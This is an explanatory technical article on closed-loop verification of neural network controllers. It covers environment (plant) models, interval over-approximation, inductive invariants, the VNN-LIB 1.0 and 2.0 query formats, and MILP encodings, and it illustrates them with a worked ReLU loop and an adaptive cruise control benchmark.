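# Environment models in the closed-loop verification of neural network controllers

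## What a network verifier checks and what a feedback loop adds

Closed-loop verification of neural network controllers means proving mathematically that a machine steered by a neural network behaves as its designers require from every starting state they allow. The network acts as the controller, reading the machine's state, or a measurement of it, and choosing an action. The environment is whatever the action affects, such as a car and the traffic ahead of it, an aircraft, or a pendulum on a cart. A proof requires an environment model, which is an explicit mathematical rule for how the state changes under an action. Control engineers call this model the plant.

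Most proof tools for neural networks contain no such rule, largely for historical reasons. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) traces much of the work to computer vision, where the task ends once a network has labelled an image. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) presented an early set of benchmarks for controllers and found that most existing methods dealt with networks in isolation, with only a handful of papers considering network and plant together. The two problems now have separate competitions. VNN-COMP compares tools on networks alone (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), while a category of the ARCH workshop's competition covers dynamical systems that contain networks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues,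 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

### The network by itself

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to each resulting number. The last layer usually omits the activation. Two activations are common in controllers. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A sigmoid unit computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The choice of activation affects verification because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A sigmoid network has no such regions, so a verifier has to bound its curves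 with simpler functions.

Let f be the function that a network computes. The standard question about it, the open-loop query, is whether

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

P describes a region of inputs and Q a condition on outputs. For example, P might let every pixel of a photograph vary by one per cent, and Q might require "stop sign" to keep the highest score. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) uses sets to express the same kind of requirement, that no permitted input may produce an output in the unsafe set. Verification can also be treated as an optimisation problem, by finding the largest value an output reaches over P and comparing it with a limit. Tools in VNN-COMP read P and Q from files in a common format, VNN-LIB.

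Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, recall from earlier work that deciding whether some permitted input to a ReLU network reaches a given set of outputs is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the inputs and outputs. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, so many verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. If the whole of this larger set satisfies Q, the network does too. If part of it violates Q, the result is inconclusive, because the network may not be able to produce the outputs in that part. For example, if the true outputs fill [0, 1] and the verifier computes [−0.2, 1.3], it can prove that the output stays below 1.5 but not that it stays below 1.2, although both are true.

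A method is sound if it never reports "verified" for a system that violates the property. Over-approximation keeps a method sound but leaves some cases undecided, so verifiers give one of three answers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists them for a leading tool as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

### Closing the loop

In control the letter f usually stands for the environment model, and the controller network gets the letter π. In discrete time the two together form the system

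x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))).

The controller reads the state x(k) and picks an action, the environment model computes the next state from the state and action, and the cycle repeats. Schilling and Zimmermann define a neural network control system as this pair of functions. Verification now concerns the trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. If the system can start anywhere in a set of states, the trajectory becomes a sequence of reachable sets, where the set at step k contains every state the system can be in at that step. The reasoning about over-approximations still applies. If a computed set contains the reachable set at step k and no unsafe states, the system is safe at that step.

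Physical systems move in continuous time, and a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) describes them, where u is the action. A digital controller still acts at intervals. Under sample-and-hold, which control engineers also call zero-order hold, the controller reads the state at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, and its action stays constant in between:

u(t) = π(x(iδ)) for every t from iδ to (i+1)δ.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) puts this rule into an ordinary differential equation by adding the action to the state as an extra variable whose derivative is zero, and resetting that variable at each sampling time.

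Verification can give different results for the discrete-time and continuous-time forms of the loop. A state can enter and leave an unsafe region between two samples, and a discrete-time proof that covers only the samples misses this. The step function may also be an approximation. For the discrete versions of their benchmarks, Sasaki and colleagues use Euler's method, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. A proof about this Euler model carries over to the differential equation only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

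### Why a bound on braking is not enough

Adaptive cruise control shows the difference between the two kinds of question. An "ego" car follows a lead car, and a network sets the ego car's acceleration. In the benchmark that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published and that Sasaki and colleagues still use, each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, and the acceleration follows the commanded value c with a short lag:

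ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v².

The last term is air drag. The network reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. It issues a new command every 0.1 seconds.

Suppose a network verifier proves that the network commands braking of at least 1 m/s² whenever the distance is 60 metres or less and the gap is closing. This open-loop result holds however the lead car moves, but whether the cars collide also depends on the closing speed and the lead car's motion. If the lead car holds a steady speed and the gap closes at 10 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² removes the closing speed within 50 metres (10²/2), and the ego car avoids a collision. At 12 m/s it needs 72 metres and hits the lead car. If the lead car itself brakes at 2 m/s², the closing speed grows even while the ego car brakes at 1 m/s².

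*NNV* (2020), a paper on the verification tool of that name, holds the network fixed and changes the environment model. With a linear model, which sets the drag coefficient to zero, the safety of the cruise controller depended on the lead car's initial speed. With the nonlinear model, the tool reported every case as UNSAFE. The paper calls this surprising and notes that the network had been trained on the linear model. If the coefficient has the value given above, drag slows a car at 30 m/s by only about 0.05 m/s each second. Because the method computes over-approximations, looser sets for the nonlinear model may therefore account for part of the change. Either way, no open-loop query about the network could have distinguished the two cases, because the network is the same in both.

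### What a closed-loop proof needs

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) represents a closed-loop problem as a tuple of eleven items. Three of them are the controller, the number of state variables and the number of control outputs. The other eight must come from outside the network. The requirements for a closed-loop proof fall into six groups by purpose.

1. It needs the dynamics, as a differential equation, a step function or some other transition rule, including the way the action enters.

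2. It needs an initial set and an unsafe or goal set, all of them sets of environment states. In the cruise-control benchmark the lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the ego car between 10 and 11 metres at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The unsafe states are those in which the distance falls below 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' worth of the ego car's speed.

3. It needs a timing rule. Sasaki and colleagues note that one competing tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, so its results concern a controller that reacts at every instant instead of every 0.1 seconds.

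4. It needs the disturbances, and any choices that the environment is free to make. One of the ARCH benchmarks adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001 to the acceleration of a small vehicle. Another has networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. A proof has to hold for all of them. The rules let tools that cannot follow every choice assume a pilot who always takes the middle value, and a proof on those terms covers that pilot alone.

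5. It needs a property over time. "Avoid" means that no trajectory enters the unsafe set within the horizon, the stretch of time that the proof covers. "Reach" means that every trajectory gets to the goal set, and "remain" that trajectories stay inside a given set for a stated period.

6. It needs a way to carry the dependence between state and action from one step to the next.

In the fifth item, "reach" can mean more than one thing. Akinwande and colleagues let each starting state arrive at the goal at its own time. Everett sets a stricter requirement, that the entire reachable set lie inside the goal at the final step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually" in which one can write such properties exactly.

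Unlike the other items, the sixth does not have to be included in the problem statement, because the equations already imply it, but a proof method can fail to preserve it.

### A loop small enough to work by hand

Take a single number x as the state and let

x(k+1) = x(k) + π(x(k)), with π(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x),

and let x(0) lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller is a real, if tiny, ReLU network with two hidden units. For positive x the first unit is active and the output is −0.5x; for negative x the second is active and the output is again −0.5x. The controller always pushes the state halfway back to zero. So x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k), and the radius of the reachable set, meaning its largest distance from zero, halves at every step.

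Suppose an engineer tries to analyze the feedback loop using only an open-loop verifier. For x in [−1, 1], the verifier correctly bounds the output to [−0.5, 0.5]. The engineer adds this interval to the state interval and gets [−1.5, 1.5] for x(1). With [−1.5, 1.5] as the next input region, the verifier returns [−0.75, 0.75], and the sum is [−2.25, 2.25]. In general, a state interval of radius r gives an output interval of radius 0.5r and a next state interval of radius 1.5r.

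| Step | True radius | Radius when the intervals are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 |

After five steps the computed set is 243 times too wide. It is still sound, because it contains every true state, but it is too wide to be useful. If the unsafe states are those beyond ±2, the calculation fails at the second step even though the system never leaves [−1, 1].

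The verifier returned a correct result for every query, and each output interval was exact. The error came from adding the interval of actions to the interval of states, which allows every pairing of state and action. A next state of 1.5 requires an action of +0.5 at x = 1, but the network gives +0.5 only at x = −1. The engineer lost the information about which action belongs to which state by reducing the network to an interval of actions.

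Tightening the interval that bounds a controller's output may not be enough to verify the closed loop. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) gives the example of a counter that should run 0, 1, 2, 3 and then return to 0. The controller outputs −1, meaning "add one", at 0, 1 and 2, and it outputs 1, meaning "reset", at 3. The strongest true statement about the actions alone is that each is −1 or 1. That statement permits the action −1 at state 3, which would take the counter to 4, so no proof that uses only the set of actions can succeed. A statement that ties the action to the state (−1 at 0 to 2, and 1 at 3) is enough to prove that the counter never reaches 4.

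Everett measured how much the lost dependence enlarges the computed box in a slightly larger case, a double integrator, which is a mass that the controller pushes back and forth along a line. The network had two layers of five neurons. A method that bounded the network first and the dynamics afterwards ended with a box about 650,000 times the area of the tightest box around sampled trajectories. Another method, Reach-LP, kept the action as a linear function of the state while it computed the next set. It took slightly less time, 0.017 seconds instead of 0.023, and its box was about 1,600 times the area of the tightest one. Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces and treating each separately reduced the factor to about 35.

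Dividing the interval helps because a smaller piece leaves less room for false pairings. If the engineer divides [−1, 1] into twenty pieces of width 0.1 and adds intervals for each, the union after five steps reaches only about 0.41, compared with 7.59 without the division. But each piece still widens by half at every step, so a long enough run undoes the gain. The number of pieces also rises steeply with the number of state variables, since halving the range of each of n variables already gives 2^n pieces.

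### A fixed horizon or all time

The calculations above stop after five steps, and a proof of that kind does not cover the sixth. The requirement in the cruise-control benchmark covers 5 seconds, or fifty decisions of the network. Whether a controller passes can depend on that time limit. In the least favourable start, the cars are 79 metres apart, the lead car is travelling at 32 m/s and braking with a command of −2, and the ego car is travelling at 30.2 m/s. If the ego car's controller does nothing, the distance after 5 seconds is about 67 metres, leaving out the small drag terms, and the distance rule requires about 52. A controller that never brakes would therefore pass, although it would break the rule after about 6.7 seconds and hit the lead car a little after 10.

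A longer horizon would help, but each extra step adds another copy of the network to the problem and another chance for the computed set to grow. Faster controllers have the same problem because a network that acts every 0.01 seconds needs 500 steps to cover the same 5 seconds. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a higher control frequency shrank the region that the method could prove safe. In practice, a higher frequency usually improves control, so improving a controller this way can make it harder to verify.

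Schilling and Zimmermann proved that when the number of steps is unbounded, no algorithm can decide, for every network control system, whether some permitted start ever leads to a target set. Their environment model only copies the action into the next state, so the difficulty comes from the feedback. A ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers can carry out one step of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can run any program. The feedback loop repeats this step to run the program, and the system reaches the target exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can predict in general. For some classes of environment model, a step-by-step search will eventually find a violation if there is one, but it may never end if there is none.

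This rules out a universal method, but proofs about particular systems are still possible. They usually use an inductive invariant, a set of states that the loop starts in and never leaves. Zhou and Tripakis state the three conditions to check: the set contains every initial state, every step from inside the set ends inside it, and the set contains no unsafe state. Together, these conditions prove that the system is safe for all time, although the second condition concerns only a single step.

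For the loop worked above, [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant because it contains all starting states, and halving a number in this interval gives another number in it. Checking a single step therefore proves that the state always stays in [−1, 1], without unrolling the loop. But the check must still track how the action depends on the state. If it adds the state and action intervals as though the two were independent, the result is [−1.5, 1.5], which is not inside [−1, 1], and the proof fails.

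Someone also has to find the invariant. One approach that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe divides the state space into finitely many cells, works out which cells can follow which, and adds successors to a collection of cells until it stops growing. For cruise control, physical insight can supply the invariant. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a simplified model in which the controller sets the relative acceleration directly and can brake with strength B. Its invariant requires the gap p to be positive and 2B·p ≥ v², where v is the relative speed. This means the gap must always be at least as long as the distance in which full braking cancels the closing speed. The proof has no time horizon, and the model's time T = 0.1 only limits how long the controller may wait between decisions.

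## The VNN-LIB query format and why it has no place for an environment

Every tool in VNN-COMP reads an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which holds a network's weights and the order of its operations, and a VNN-LIB file, which holds the property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that the VNN-LIB file does not define the function f. It constrains the inputs and outputs of f, and the verifier takes f itself from the accompanying ONNX file. An environment model would have to go into one of these files, and neither format has an obvious place for it.

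### A query in version 1.0

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. Names that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and names that begin with Y for its outputs. A query about the controller π of the example loop might look like this:

```
; Input bounds
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))

; Output bounds
(assert (>= Y0 0.6))
```

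Operators come before the things they compare, so the first assertion means −1 ≤ X0 ≤ 1. Together the assertions describe a counterexample, so the solver searches for a state between −1 and 1 at which the controller's action is 0.6 or more. The largest action on that interval is 0.5, so the correct answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable). Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, this means that the property holds. The engineer therefore has to write the negation of what the controller should do. Large networks also need long files, because every input gets its own bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an image robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

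Suppose the engineer wants to know where the example loop can be after two steps. This requires the state x(1) = x(0) + π(x(0)) and a second action, π(x(1)). The query covers only one run of the network, whose output is Y0, and every variable in the language is an input or output of that run. The engineer therefore has no variable for x(1) or the second action. The language also has no step counter, duration or operators such as "always" and "eventually".

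It is unclear whether version 1.0 allows the sum X0 + Y0. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one, but Ladner and colleagues count linear arithmetic constraints among the things that 1.0 could not express. Version 1.0 never had a formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented incompatible variants, so the answer probably depended on the solver. The sum matters for control because X0 + Y0 is the next state of the example loop. A solver that accepts it can search [−1, 1] for a state whose successor lies outside [−1, 1]. If the solver proves that there is none, [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant.

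### An aircraft encounter as a single moment

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and Cordeiro and colleagues call the benchmark based on it the oldest in neural network verification. The benchmark's networks take five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds in an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system, called the "ownship", and an intruder. They output one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right or "clear of conflict". Engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for the benchmark. Property 3 requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship.

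In VNN-LIB, the condition on the intruder becomes an interval for each of the five inputs, and the advisory becomes a constraint on the outputs. The engineers used their knowledge of flight to choose the intervals, but the query doesn't include that knowledge. The query describes a set of moments at which one particular advisory would be wrong, and contains nothing about where the aircraft will be a second later.

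A network can therefore satisfy property 3 and still allow a collision. It could advise weak left, then weak right a second later, and keep alternating while the intruder approaches. None of these advisories is "clear of conflict", so each satisfies the property. Conversely, a violation may be harmless if it occurs at a combination of distance, angles and speeds that no real encounter produces.

VerticalCAS, a related system that Sasaki and colleagues use as a closed-loop benchmark, shows how much a query about the encounter itself would have to include. The state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate, the time until the two aircraft have no horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. This time falls by one second at each step, and the pilot's acceleration changes the climb rate. The previous advisory determines which of nine networks runs next. The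 danger is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. VNN-LIB version 1.0 can only express a condition on one of the nine networks at one moment.

### Why the format stops at the network

Everett's explanation, that much of the work grew out of computer vision, is true of many benchmarks but incomplete. Cordeiro and colleagues say that verification started with networks used as controllers in autonomous systems, and that researchers later extended it to properties such as robustness to small changes in an image. Property 3 belongs to that early work on controllers and already has the form "P implies Q". Image classification gave researchers little reason to go beyond this form. The 2022 VNN-COMP website listed the ACAS Xu networks and classifiers for two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR, as expected benchmarks, and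 the same kind of query worked for both the controllers and the classifiers.

The verifiers' algorithms are a stronger reason. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey's *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* explains that VNN-LIB deliberately limits a query to the network's inputs and outputs because most solvers rely on abstract interpretation to handle networks of useful size. In abstract interpretation, a solver passes a whole set of values through the layers from input to output. A variable that is not on this path has no place in the calculation. SMT-LIB has no such limit, so a user can declare as many variables as the problem needs and write the network's equations in the same file.

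Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two positive numbers, a0 and a1, and a network that receives their sum and difference. In SMT-LIB, the user declares a0 and a1 and writes x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1. In VNN-LIB, someone must first solve these equations for a0 and a1, then write the condition that both are positive as 0.5(x0 + x1) > 0 and 0.5(x0 − x1) > 0. Their compiler, part of the specification tool Vehicle, does this algebra automatically. Algebra alone cannot express a feedback loop in version 1.0, because the next state has to go back into the network and a query covers only one run of the network.

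A separate obstacle is that solvers can handle only certain operations. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) describes the methods available at the time, which exploited the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. These methods can represent some systems, such as linear systems in discrete time, but not the nonlinear dynamics of a typical machine. The cruise-control benchmark, for example, includes air drag, which depends on v². One could train a ReLU network to approximate the dynamics and verify that, but Ivanov and colleagues object that it is unclear how properties of the approximation relate to properties of the real system. A proven bound on the approximation error would relate the two, but someone has to derive it.

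This obstacle is only part of the explanation, because the example loop is a linear system in discrete time, and version 1.0 cannot express two steps of it. The obstacle has also become smaller. Several tools in the 2026 competition handle sigmoids, and one power-systems benchmark has trigonometric functions inside the network. Support for nonlinear terms in the property has been slower, and Daggitt and colleagues say that solvers that accept nonlinear constraints are rare.

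VNN-COMP's rules give developers little incentive to add an environment. An instance consists of a network, a property with a precondition and a postcondition, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A developer who adds a plant model to a verifier therefore gains no points. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, so one that required a plant model would need votes from teams whose tools could not read it. The competition has probably helped to preserve the format's limits, but open-loop queries were already normal when it began in 2020.

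The solvers' algorithms are the most important of these reasons. They are why queries are restricted to network variables, and they would still be an obstacle if the competition changed its rules. A query language could easily include differential equations, but most of the solvers would have no method for handling them.

### What current verifiers accept

Readers can check the claim that most network verifiers have no place for an environment model against developers' descriptions of their tools. Ladner and colleagues reproduce these descriptions for the thirteen tools that eleven teams entered in 2026. Marabou, a long-established verifier, was not among them, but Wu (2024) describes its version 2.0. The table compares Marabou with four of the thirteen tools.

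| Tool | Input, as its developers describe it | Place for an environment model |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | General computation graphs, with functions such as ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions | No separate place, but a graph can include a step of the environment |
| Marabou | Several network formats and a Python interface; linear constraints and more than ten types of nonlinear constraint | No separate place |
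| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks; several activations, including sigmoid and softmax | None mentioned |
| nnenum | ReLU networks, including convolutional ones | None mentioned |
| NNV | Many types of network, and neural network control systems | Yes, it accepts plant models |

Of the thirteen entrants' descriptions, only those of CORA and NNV mention controllers in a feedback loop, and CORA's developers use only the open-loop part of their tool for the competition. A short description may omit a feature, so this count is rough. α,β-CROWN also shows that a tool without a separate place for the environment may still be able to analyse one if the user can present it as part of a network.

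### Merging the environment into the ONNX file

Users who need more than one run of a network have usually worked around version 1.0 by building a larger network. For two steps of the example loop, the engineer creates an ONNX graph that takes x(0) as input, passes it through a copy of the controller, and adds the result to x(0) to get x(1). The graph then passes x(1) through a second copy and adds that result to x(1) to get the output, x(2). The solver receives a network with one input and one output, so a 1.0 query can check whether the output ever exceeds 2.

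Two of the 2026 benchmarks, lsnc_relu and cersyve, appear to use this approach. lsnc_relu concerns Lyapunov stability, which engineers prove by finding a function of the state that decreases as the system moves, so any proof must account for the system's dynamics. The benchmark is available as a 1.0 query, and 1.0 has no other place for the dynamics, so the ONNX file must contain them in some form. The same reasoning applies to cersyve, which concerns neural certificates for control systems. Both are small, with 275 parameters in lsnc_relu and between about 1,000 and 4,000 in cersyve.

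Roy and colleagues identify two drawbacks of merging. First, the solver receives only one large graph, so it cannot share bounds between copies of the same network. In the two-step graph, a solver that has analyzed the controller on [−1, 1] has to repeat the analysis for the second copy. Second, the file that the solver verifies is no longer the file that runs in the machine. An error in the program that assembles the graph would go unnoticed, since the solver would correctly verify the wrong system.

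The environment must also be built from operations that ONNX provides and the solver supports, and ONNX does not define all of these precisely. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explains convolution in one sentence with no mathematical definition, and even the entry for addition refers readers to other software for some details. A working group began to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems in 2024, but Roy and colleagues report that the subset still had no release date in 2026.

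Merging alone also does not solve the problem of lost dependence between state and action. If a solver propagates plain intervals through the merged graph, the intervals widen at every step, as they did in the engineer's hand calculation, and the solver cannot prove that x(2) stays below 2.

### Two steps of the loop in version 2.0

Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026. The new version has a formal grammar, a type system and a precise mathematical meaning. Its developers used the proof assistant Agda to check the definitions for consistency.

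A query now consists of a version number, one or more network declarations, and assertions, in that order. Each declaration names a network's inputs and outputs, and the user supplies an ONNX file for each network. The declaration "equal-to" means that two declared networks use the same ONNX file, so the solver can reuse results about one for the other. A similar declaration, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights. Assertions can add, subtract and multiply variables, including variables from different networks.

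These features are enough for two steps of the example loop. The following query is an illustration based on the grammar that Roy and colleagues publish, and it omits the version line at the top:

```
(declare-network step0
  (declare-input x0 real [1])
  (declare-output u0 real [1]))

(declare-network step1
  (equal-to step0)
  (declare-input x1 real [1])
  (declare-output u1 real [1]))

(assert (>= x0[0] -1.0))
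(assert (<= x0[0] 1.0))
(assert (== x1[0] (+ x0[0] u0[0])))
(assert (or (> (+ x1[0] u1[0]) 2.0)
            (< (+ x1[0] u1[0]) -2.0)))
```

The notation [1] declares a one-number list, and [0] picks out that number. The first two assertions give the starting set. The third is the environment model, x(1) = x(0) + π(x(0)), which connects the two copies of the controller. The last describes a violation, in which x(2) is above 2 or below −2. Since x(2) is always a quarter of x(0), no starting state satisfies all four assertions, and the correct answer is "unsat".

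By choosing the type "real", the user permits the solver to treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, as many solvers do. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, so the user also accepts that the verification result may be unsound for the network as it runs. In a feedback loop, the rounding error from one step enters the next.

Rounding also complicates counterexamples. For a query like the one above, a solver that finds a violation must supply values for both x0 and x1, with x1 equal to a sum that includes the controller's output. The 2026 competition recalculates outputs with a fixed version of the ONNX software, and unless the solver's arithmetic matches it exactly, the equation will probably fail slightly. The rules allow an error of up to 0.0001 in constraints on outputs. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns full points, but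 it cannot overturn another tool's claim to have proved the property.

If an unknown disturbance of up to 0.01 acts on the state, the engineer can replace the equation for x1 with two inequalities that keep x1 within 0.01 of x0 + u0, and allow the same margin in the final assertion. The engineer could include a proven bound on the error of Euler's method in the same way. To cover more steps, the engineer adds more declarations, each of which must refer to step0 because "equal-to" cannot refer to a network that itself contains an "equal-to".

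### What version 2.0 still lacks

The new language has no derivatives, so an engineer must convert a differential equation into a step formula before using it in a query. It also has no operator for "at every future step", so checking fifty decisions of the cruise controller would take fifty network declarations. An engineer who already has an inductive invariant needs only one.

All variables still belong to declared networks, so any part of the state the controller does not read has no variable. This would also limit queries about almost any realistic controller. The cruise-control network, for example, does not receive the cars' accelerations. To track them, the engineer would have to write each acceleration as an expression in earlier quantities, and the expression would grow with every step.

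Assertions also support only addition, subtraction and multiplication. They can express the v² in the drag term, but they cannot directly express the sine and cosine terms in two of the benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues use. The unicycle, a simple car model, moves with velocity x4·cos(x3) in one direction, and the equations for a cart stabilised by an internal rotating arm include the term 0.1·sin(x3).

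Both of these limits have a workaround that version 1.0 did not permit. The engineer can put one step of the environment into its own ONNX file and declare it as another network, with the whole state and the action as its inputs. Assertions then connect it to the controller. The controller's file is still the one that runs in the machine, which avoids one of the drawbacks of merging. Both files must use the same version of the ONNX operators, because a solver should report an error if they differ. But the solver still needs a method for bounding sines and cosines, and the environment's file still contains a step formula rather than a differential equation.

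Roy and colleagues, who developed VNN-LIB 2.0, had other uses in mind for multiple networks, such as comparing a network with a retrained version of itself, proving that an output always rises with an input, and checking an encoder together with its decoder. Most of these tasks place networks side by side. The grammar also permits feedback, in which each run of the network depends on the one before, but the paper does not discuss it.

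### Which solvers read it

Support for version 2.0 of the format is still partial. All benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in both 1.0 and 2.0 versions, and Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back to the 1.0 file when they did not recognise a construct. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track came only in 2.0. One of these is a nonlinear version of adaptive cruise control, with a single network and fifty instances. Two others use ACAS Xu networks, and the fourth has a network with several kinds of input.

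PyRAT's developers say they extended it to handle 2.0 queries with multiple inputs and networks. The teams behind α,β-CROWN, n2v, SuperSimple and vibecheck also entered all the benchmarks, while CORA's team entered the two that use ACAS Xu but not the cruise-control one. SobolBox, a tool that searches for violations by sampling, reads only version 1.0. Entering a benchmark is weak evidence of support, though, because a tool that returns "unknown" every time loses no points. SuperSimple's developer submitted it as a deliberately basic baseline.

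A solver could comply fully with the standard and still be unable to read the two-step query, because the standard lets solvers declare that they accept only one network at a time. Roy and colleagues present this as a way for developers to adopt the new format gradually. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these declarations by installing each registered solver and running the "supports" command. An engineer can then search for solvers by the arithmetic and network operations a problem needs, for instance polynomial constraints.

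### No common format for the closed loop

The closed-loop competition has no equivalent of VNN-LIB. Sasaki and colleagues report that its organisers still share plant models in a plain form, such as MATLAB functions, and each team extracts the differential equations from them. The specifications are in a plain text file. Only the controllers come in a standard format, since almost all are available in ONNX.

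Some details that determine whether a controller is safe are therefore not in any file that all the tools can read. In the benchmark with the cart and rotating arm, 10 must be subtracted from one controller's network output to get the action, and the outputs of two other controllers must be multiplied by 11. For the unicycle, the team has to subtract 20. Each control period is also given in the written description. A team that overlooks one of these instructions will analyse a different system, and its tool cannot detect the mistake.

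Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard like VNN-LIB that would specify the starting set and the type of property, such as "reach" or "avoid". They also consider a single file that would describe how the controller and plant connect, how often the controller acts and what the system must do. This would let tools run benchmarks automatically and make it easier to enter new tools.

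## How NSVerify, VenMAS and OVERT turn the loop into one optimisation problem

A closed-loop query needs a single language that can describe both the controller and the environment model. Researchers at Imperial College London adopted one from outside neural network verification, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). A MILP is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, often with a linear quantity to maximise. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi either find values that satisfy the whole list or prove that none exist. They do not distinguish between constraints from the network and constraints from the environment model.

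### An agent, an environment and a number of steps

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) study discrete-time neural network control systems. They call the controller an agent and the environment model a transition function. The agent is a ReLU network that takes the whole current state as input and has no memory of earlier states.

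NSVerify takes such a system, a number n and a target set, and determines whether any permitted initial state leads into the target set after exactly n steps. If the target is the unsafe set, a "no" proves that the system is safe at step n, so proving safety over ten steps takes ten queries. At the time, its developers knew of no other tool that could verify a network and its environment together.

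The transition function and the sets must be expressible as linear constraints, with integer variables where needed. This allows piecewise-linear environments as well as linear ones. One example in the paper is a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10. The controller pushes it with a force a between −1 and 1 for one second, which changes the position from p to p + u + a/2 and the velocity from u to u + a. If the cart would pass either end of the track, it stops there with velocity zero. The stops make the function piecewise linear, and a MILP can represent them exactly.

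### One binary variable for each ReLU

The only part of a ReLU network that is not already linear is max(0, z), which has two cases. A MILP represents the choice between them with a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four constraints define the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints give y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. When δ = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. NSVerify uses the same construction with one large constant M in place of both u and −l.

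The controller of the example loop has two ReLUs, one applied to x and one to −x. Let a and b be their outputs, and suppose the state at step k lies between −r and r. One step of the loop becomes

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x(k), a ≤ r·δ, a ≤ x(k) + r·(1 − δ),

b ≥ 0, b ≥ −x(k), b ≤ r·γ, b ≤ −x(k) + r·(1 − γ),

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5a + 0.5b,

where δ and γ are binary. The last line is the environment model with the controller's output layer written into it. Each step adds two binary variables, so two steps need four and fifty steps need a hundred.

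To check whether x(2) can reach 2, the engineer writes out two copies of these constraints, adds −1 ≤ x(0) ≤ 1 and x(2) ≥ 2, and runs the solver. The solver finds that no solution exists, which proves that x(2) cannot reach 2. If the engineer instead maximises x(2), the solver returns 0.25, the exact maximum. The false pairings of state and action that ruined the interval calculation cannot arise, because the same variable x(k) appears in both the network constraints and the environment equation.

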